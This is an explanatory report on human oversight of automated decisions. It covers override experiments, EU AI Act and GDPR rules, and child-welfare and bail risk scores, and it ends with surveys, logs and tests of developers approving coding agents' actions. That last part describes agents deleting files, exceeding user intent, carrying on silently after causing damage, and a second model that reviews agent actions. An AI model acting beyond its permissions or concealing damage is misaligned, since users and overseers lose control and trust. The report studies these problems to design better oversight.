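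Nearly all of that improvement came from following the AI more often when it was right. The displays made no detectable difference when the AI was wrong. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so by the override rule these people would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues had found something similar when they let people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. People found the AI's help more useful in the tasks about defendants, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong predictions.

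These experiments changed what accompanied the advice, while Kirchner and colleagues changed how the model wrote its answer, so neither result refutes the other. A solution written in small steps gives a reviewer something to check, whereas an explanation of which inputs mattered may only give them another reason to agree.

### What a staged surprise can show

The researchers in these experiments already knew every case that was unfamiliar to the AI. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing their data and chose those that made the AI's accuracy fall the most. This was a sensible way to get a measurable effect, but the resulting ten-point fall does not estimate how much accuracy an AI would lose in a real court. They also point out that changes outside the laboratory can be gradual, whereas their participants saw cases from two clearly separate age groups.

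Unfamiliar cases and bad advice are also much more common in experiments than at work. Half the cases in Liu and colleagues' tasks were unfamiliar, and the AI was wrong on about 45% of the young defendants. The art participants received misleading advice in five of 24 cases. People who sign up for a study of AI advice can guess that some of it will be bad, and they have to stay alert for an hour at most. An approver who has seen 1,000 good suggestions in a row has much less reason to look closely at the next one, so experiments may well overstate how many errors people catch at work.

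It may also understate what experts can do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used lay people or crowd workers. A judge knows things about young defendants that an online worker shown seven facts does not. However, the professionals in the dermatology task show that expertise can also lead people to reject good advice.

An experiment can show whether people catch a particular error under particular conditions and which display or training helps, but not how often such errors will occur or whether people would catch one that no experimenter thought of. A hospital could test doctors under more realistic conditions by occasionally adding a past case with a known AI mistake to their ordinary lists, at about the rate such mistakes naturally occur, and recording whether they override the AI. At one planted case in every 1,000, it would need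 50,000 cases to collect 50 responses.

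## Records of human overrides in public services, and the laws that require them

Legislators have written into law the assumption that people who can override an automated system will do so when they should. A hospital that mixed old AI mistakes into its doctors' lists would be testing that assumption. Public agencies have used risk scores for years, and their records show how officials responded to wrong scores that nobody had planted as a test.

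### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It must also match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

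The most detailed part lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises people who make decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
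- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the deployer may also act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

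None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which the original Act set at August 2030.

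Article 14 does not require anyone to show that overseers catch mistakes, so a reviewer with good training, a clear display and a stop button could meet its requirements and still approve everything.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

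Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee glances at a credit score and clicks "refuse", the bank could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a human formally made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a version of this problem in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

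The Court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency could explain the score but would have had no duty to explain it to the applicant, and the lender usually couldn't explain it.

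Under the judgment, the legal position depends partly on what people do with a score. Suppose staff at one bank refuse 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while staff at another refuse 60 after looking at payslips and savings. The first bank probably draws strongly on the score and the second may not, but the Court did not set a percentage. A low override rate does not necessarily show weak oversight, since staff who check every case carefully will seldom override a score that is nearly always right.

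The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

The best-known criticism of such laws is that people can't do what the laws require. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed kinds of risk score in the United States, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. The policies ranged from the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions to a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

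Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight, and the policies rarely cite evidence that they can. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who made the final decision.

He proposes that an agency first justify in writing both the algorithm and the human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

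The reply is that agencies can design and test oversight. An official who sees only a score has little information to work with, and may do much better with the original records, enough time and a colleague to consult. Article 14 relies on this idea when it calls for suitable interfaces and training.

Green would accept oversight that had passed a test, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. But under Article 14, a provider can sell a system before any such test, once it has made oversight possible, whereas Green would keep the system out of use until the agency had evidence that oversight works. This difference matters less the more often officials override well without such a test, and the best records on that come from child welfare.

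### A hotline and a score from 1 to 20

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people call a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Workers can "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate the family, or screen it out. They have little time and often only a vague account, and a mistake can frighten a family with a needless investigation or leave a child in danger.

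A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare. Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool searches hundreds of items in county records, including earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. In its first version, one model predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if workers screened out the current report. Another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if they screened it in.

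The two models each give every child a score from 1 to 20, and workers see only the highest score. If one child scores 1 and 15 and a sibling scores 10 and 3, the screen shows 15. If a foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor can still screen the report out but has to document the reason.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathers information, assesses the danger and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. The caseworker therefore commits to an opinion before seeing the tool's score, which some researchers recommend to guard against over-reliance.

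### Scores that were wrong

For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for information that existed. A parent with a record, for example, might appear to have none. After the county disclosed the fault, researchers could compare the score workers saw with the score the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) made this comparison for 11,802 reports, excluding those in which workers had no choice. It used data from before and after the tool's introduction.

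Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards their choices followed its scores more closely. Among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

However, the workers did not simply follow the wrong scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They screened in roughly the same share of cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

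These decisions also look sensible given what investigators found. Among the families they visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases shown with the "mandatory" label, and 57% of those shown with it by mistake. In the middle of the scale, overestimates had little visible effect on their decisions. Some of the mistakenly labeled cases may have warranted investigation for other reasons, but a family with an inflated score could not rely on a worker to notice the error.

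De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly attribute the workers' corrections to how the work was set up. Workers could still open the original records, where the missing information was intact, and they knew how to read those records because they had done the job without a score. They seem to have corrected the errors without knowing about the fault, by giving weight to what they had read and heard. Someone hired after 2016 might not have had that practice. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same concern about operators who have only ever supervised a machine.

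The study has two limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault was not a severe test. The "right" scores were also only what the model would have calculated from correct data, and recalculating them sometimes used details that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. The researchers think these changes had little effect on the scores.

### Overrides and race

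Cheng and colleagues asked whether the same workers made outcomes more or less equal between Black and white children. They compared the workers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every case that scored 15 or more.

The county later sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected results. A child who appears in several reports counts once for each.

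| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the automatic rule's would have been. Their overrides prevented the tool from widening the disparity, but there is little sign that the workers and the tool together reduced it, because it was almost the same as before the tool was introduced.

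The comparison also makes the workers look somewhat better than it should. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 as the cut-off partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the corrected data, however, the rule would have screened in about 59% of these children, while workers screened in about 47%, and investigating more families leaves more room for a gap in percentage points. The disparity is still larger under the rule when measured as a ratio. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation under the rule, compared with 16% under the workers.

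A smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result, because one group of children may be in more danger than another. The data also don't show whether the workers were more accurate than the tool alone. In the original analysis, the tool was right more often by 4.5 percentage points, but in the corrected analysis, the workers were right more often by two points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way.

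Interviews with 13 caseworkers and supervisors, and observation of their work, help explain the overrides. The workers said that the score did not properly account for the allegation itself. In one observed case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and someone had reported her for the same thing before. The score was low enough that the tool recommended no investigation, and the caseworker decided to override it. In another, a family scored 20, largely because of its long history with public services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in a visit.

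Many also believed that the tool gave high scores to families who relied on public services and low scores to families who could pay for private therapists. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. Five caseworkers said they did consider how racial bias might affect who gets reported. Most workers called the smaller disparity an unintended result of looking at each case as a whole, according to a shorter article with the same title (GroupLens, 2022). The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the period in the data, when workers were using a newer version of the tool, so they are better evidence of how workers reason than of what caused the earlier figures.

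### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a similar score in a large Colorado county; neither Allegheny study used random assignment. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized which households' scores were visible to the teams that screened reports. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams had about five members each, decided unanimously, and could ignore the score. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

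The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which were unavailable to both the model and the teams. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into one index. When teams had the score, children's later harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), about a tenth of the difference in harm between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although this result was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068).

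These figures are somewhat uncertain because Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combined them. The results for race are weaker still, because only 170 of the children were Black, and the apparent narrowing of health differences between groups could be due to chance.

Teams that saw the score chose different families to investigate at every level of risk, but they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring families more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those in which the team had recorded uncertainty in its notes.

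Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and the difference between old and new events. The score did not use the current allegation. The agency had deliberately limited the score's inputs, partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. This supports the view that agencies can design good oversight, though nobody compared the narrow score with a broader one.

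The trial randomised the score and left the human in charge throughout, so it is a test of augmentation. To find out whether the human's last word added anything, the researchers would have needed a group in which the algorithm decided alone, and the law did not allow that. They made an estimate instead, using the children whose teams had no score:

1. They imagined a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, which was about the share that teams investigated.
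2. Where the rule and the team agreed, they used what had actually happened to the child.
3. Where the team had investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. This favours the algorithm.
4. Where the rule would have investigated but the team had not, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did better than the rule, but the difference could have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together outperformed either alone. The trial gives good evidence that they outperformed people alone, but only suggestive evidence that they outperformed the algorithm alone.

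They also estimated that the rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. A mandatory rule for the highest scores, like Allegheny's, would not have added much either. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer far more harm than average when teams worked without the score, but close to the average when teams had it. The teams with the score had apparently already found most of the children in danger.

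### Judges who widened the gap

In Kentucky, overrides had the opposite effect on racial disparity. Judges there receive a risk score and a recommendation when deciding whether a defendant must pay bail to stay out of jail before trial. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, judges' decisions with the score were more racially unequal than both the recommendations alone and judges' decisions before they had the score.

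De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the widening occurred because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

The first source can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In this invented example, the tool recommends release without bail for 100 low-risk defendants in each of two counties.

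| | White defendants | Black defendants | Judges follow the tool | White released | Black released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 90 | 10 | 80% | 72 | 8 |
| County B | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 140 | 60 | | 92 (66%) | 28 (47%) |

The tool treated all 200 defendants the same, and so did each judge, but white defendants were much more likely to be released. If judges within a county also override the tool more often for Black defendants, the gap grows. An official who reviewed each judge's overrides separately would see only this second problem.

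Overrides narrowed the gap in Allegheny, where the tool alone would have produced more unequal results than the workers did, but widened it in Kentucky, where the recommendations were more equal than the judges' decisions. Overrides move results towards the habits of the people who make them, so whether they improve the results depends on those habits.

The child-welfare workers and the judges may also have had different kinds of information. The workers had a fresh allegation and intact records that the score had missed, and in formal models a useful override requires this kind of private knowledge. Judges may also know something the score lacks, but that can't easily explain higher override rates for Black defendants with the same risk level unless the extra information was consistently worse for them. The child-welfare decisions also passed through at least two people, whereas a judge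 usually sets bail alone. No study has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

Article 14 would treat the two cases alike, because the Kentucky judges and the Allegheny supervisors could both disregard the recommendation in any particular situation. The child-welfare records are good evidence against the claim that people generally can't correct an algorithm, but the contrast with Kentucky strengthens Green's proposal. The existence of an override power doesn't show whether it will help, so an agency needs evidence from its own staff, its own tool and the people they decide about.

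### Outcomes for the decisions not taken

Getting that evidence from records is harder than it sounds, because an agency never learns what would have followed from the other decision.

Suppose workers screen out 100 reports that the score recommended investigating, and ten of the children are hospitalized with injuries within a year. The records would look the same whether visits would have prevented all ten injuries, in which case the overrides did serious harm, or none of them, in which case the overrides spared 100 families an investigation without harming the children.

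The opposite override, in which workers investigate families despite low scores, is also hard to evaluate. Suppose workers investigate 100 such families, and five of the children go into foster care. Those placements don't prove the workers right, because a child seldom goes into foster care unless somebody has visited the home. If the workers had followed the score, its low prediction would probably have come true. Cheng and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their own measure of accuracy, which counts an investigation as correct if the child later goes into foster care or somebody soon reports the family again.

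Court records have the same gap. Nobody can check whether a judge was right to overrule a low risk score and jail a defendant, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime outside.

The Colorado trial avoided part of the problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not they were investigated, and by comparing randomly assigned groups. It could show that a set of decisions was better on average, but not which overrides were right. An agency could learn more by saving each caseworker's recommendation before the score appears, which would at least show when the score changed the caseworker's mind. To learn whether those changes were improvements, it could use a lottery to choose which reports to investigate among those its staff consider equally doubtful. The agency can't investigate them all, but few officials would want to defend a lottery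 after a child had died.

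## Logs and surveys of people who approve AI agents' actions

A developer working with a coding agent may have to approve or reject dozens of commands in a day, whereas a child-welfare hotline supervisor decides on one family at a time. The software can log each of the developer's decisions. Such logs, together with surveys, show how people use final authority when they must exercise it repeatedly, but they seldom show whether a given decision was right.

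### How an agent asks for permission

In a coding agent, the language model proposes actions. The program around it checks each proposal against its rules, then carries it out, refuses it, or stops and asks the user. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file.

Users can typically allow an action once, allow actions of that kind for the rest of the session, or allow them permanently. Many agents also have a setting that turns off approval requests, which users call "YOLO mode". Allowing an action once is level 5 on the ten-level scale. A standing permission moves later actions of the same kind to level 7 or higher, where the user learns about them afterwards, if at all.

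A standing permission can cover much more than the action that prompted it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed the editing command and offered to stop asking about it in future, which would have covered edits to other files too. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. They warn that each click on "always allow" expands an agent's permissions and that nothing later narrows them.

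Someone reviewing an agent's finished code can compare the changes with the old version line by line and return to them later, but someone approving an action has to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of other work. Some effects also never appear in the code, which may look correct even if the agent read a file of passwords or deleted a colleague's database table.

### What developers say they do

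Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they review the agents' code and approve their actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the survey provides little evidence that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions.

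The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it includes developers who often approved only one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of respondents who did so ranged from 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. A quick look may be enough for a familiar, low-risk action, but it is harder to justify for sensitive files.

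More worryingly, developers who gave their agents more independence tended to look less closely at requests, and did not make up for it with other safeguards. People who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to skip close review. Of this group, 70% often approved something without it, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. This gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people careful, though it probably isn't the cause of their carelessness.

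Developers who habitually inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

The sample is not representative of developers. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through the paid survey site Prolific, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the discarded submissions came from social-media recruits who finished suspiciously fast, and this filter may have removed some genuine answers and kept some fake ones. The answers are self-reports covering a month in the summer of 2026, with no record of what respondents clicked. The survey didn't ask which actions they had already allowed permanently.

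Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Respondents could choose several answers, and 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close checking defeats the purpose of the agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

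These participants were also volunteers, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People probably overstate how careful they are. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but in the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described partial understanding or none.

### When the prompt does not show the effect

Even someone who reads every word of an approval prompt can judge only what it shows. Suppose an agent working on a collection of recipes asks to run "make tidy". "Make" is a program that looks up "tidy" in a file and follows the instructions listed there. Last month, those instructions removed blank lines. Since then, a colleague has added one that sorts the recipes alphabetically, but the request looks the same. To find out what it does, the developer would have to open the file and read any other program it starts.

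A long command can be just as unhelpful. The command Codex displayed to replace a single word contained several instructions, including a check that the file existed and a search of the result. Most people would need a while to work out that it would change only one word.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing files on people's computers. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with the user's review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A few involved both.

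Of the three causes, users' approvals contributed to the fewest reports. The model's errors contributed to 168, and the program around the model, including its technical guards, contributed to 218. Improving how users approve actions would therefore leave many of the causes in place.

The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people who lose files are probably more likely to post about it than people who refuse a bad command. They are more useful for studying what happens after a failure. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time. In cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

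### What usage data show

Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, this figure is by itself weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, since most of the requests may well be harmless.

Anthropic got better evidence from a test in which it hired 1,053 people through a research firm to work on code in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary approval request. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them.

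The testers had little reason to protect a practice environment, and developers may take more care with their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support a new feature. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

Many users have also decided they don't want approval requests. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

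In earlier data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Blockchain News reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder says that they don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled but remained below one turn in ten.

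### Lost vigilance or a move to monitoring

These figures could mean that experienced users clicked "allow" so often that they stopped paying attention and then turned the requests off, or that they moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* favours the second explanation and describes people letting the agent run and stepping in when needed.

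The rise in interruptions does not by itself show that people paid more attention. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a request, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise simply because people switched to automatic approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Anthropic also says, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

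The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers do monitor agents, but mainly to correct their work rather than to stop dangerous commands. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

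Monitoring therefore seems to let people direct the work as a whole, but it protects them less against a single quick action. A developer who notices a bad redesign after ten minutes loses only that time, whereas a command that deletes a table may finish before anyone has read it. Interrupting the agent, or pressing a stop button of the kind the EU's AI Act calls for, will not restore the table.

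Both readings may be right about the same person. An experienced user could be better than a beginner at keeping the work on course but worse at preventing sudden damage. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people who watch an agent work and interrupt it look less closely at approval requests, but they leave this for others to test.

### Rules that users write themselves

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who worked outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

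One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automatic reviewer approved eight harmless actions and sent the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Person decides every action | Automatic review, then person | User-written rules |
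|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests shown to each person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when a request for an excessive action appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every request themselves (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked a smaller share than the group with automatic review, but that difference was less certain. They saw fewer requests than people who decided every one, and spent less time in total, though the difference in time could have been due to chance.

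Most of the rules left the decision to the person, since 114 of the 140 were "ask". When people had chosen "allow" or "never" in advance, the rules blocked 31 of 46 excessive actions, but when they had chosen "ask", they later refused only 66 of 199. It is unclear why they approved so readily, though writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, and nobody stood to lose real money or messages. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved. The result is stronger evidence against this way of asking for rules than against rules in general, since a short list of firm prohibitions might have done better.

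### Automatic review

Another option is to have a second AI model check the agent's actions. Claude Code's version became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

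In the test with the paid testers, automatic review blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring their final approval as well would have raised the total blocked to just 943.

However, these commands were clearly dangerous, and such commands are the easiest for an automated reviewer to catch without human help. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Permission to tidy up a proposed change, for example, doesn't include permission to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much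 higher miss rate, 81%, in a test that used ambiguous requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. That is reasonable if automatic review leaves people few enough requests to read properly.

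### Plans and limits by risk

People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan describes the goal and scope of the work, the areas where developers most often say agents go wrong. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

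The 39% figure doesn't show that people rejected the right plans, and some may have changed their minds. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Approving plans is probably a good way to catch misunderstandings, but it has to be combined with some control over the agent's actions.

That control could depend on risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and a few are always forbidden. Claude Code's automatic mode is similar. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because the developer can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go to the automatic reviewer.

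Developers who set agents' permissions on their own do not seem to match them closely to the work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security, explained 2%. They suggest that teams agree on limits instead of leaving them to each person's habits.

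The type of action is only a rough guide to risk, since a deletion matters much less when there is a backup. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission requests show whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

### Actions that can be undone

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that makes nearly every change reversible. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the user's real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the system shows the agent which files changed and saves a snapshot that the agent can return to. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the agent needs the user's permission before it reads a sensitive file.

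Agents received 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

With such a system, the developer no longer has to predict what "make tidy" will do. They can run it, see that it has changed the order of the recipes, and restore the original order. Someone still has to read the list of changes at the end, and a tired user might accept it as quickly as any other request. A file system also can't recall an email or a payment. For ordinary work on files, though, this looks like the best alternative because a mistaken approval can be undone.

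When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more independence, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work and 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. But as Bainbridge warned, more reliable agents would also give their users less practice at noticing failures, so being able to undo those failures would be more valuable.

### What a request leaves out

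A series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent has permission to send files. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

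In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from AI agents, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. When they could also see the exact action, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 33%. When the display organised the same facts around their combined effect, they approved 24%, though the drop from 33% could be due to chance.

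A typical decision took 33 seconds with the better display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. That difference would add nearly half an hour to a day with 100 requests. People using the better display also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. As in other staged tests, the volunteers probably had more reason to stay alert than people at work do.

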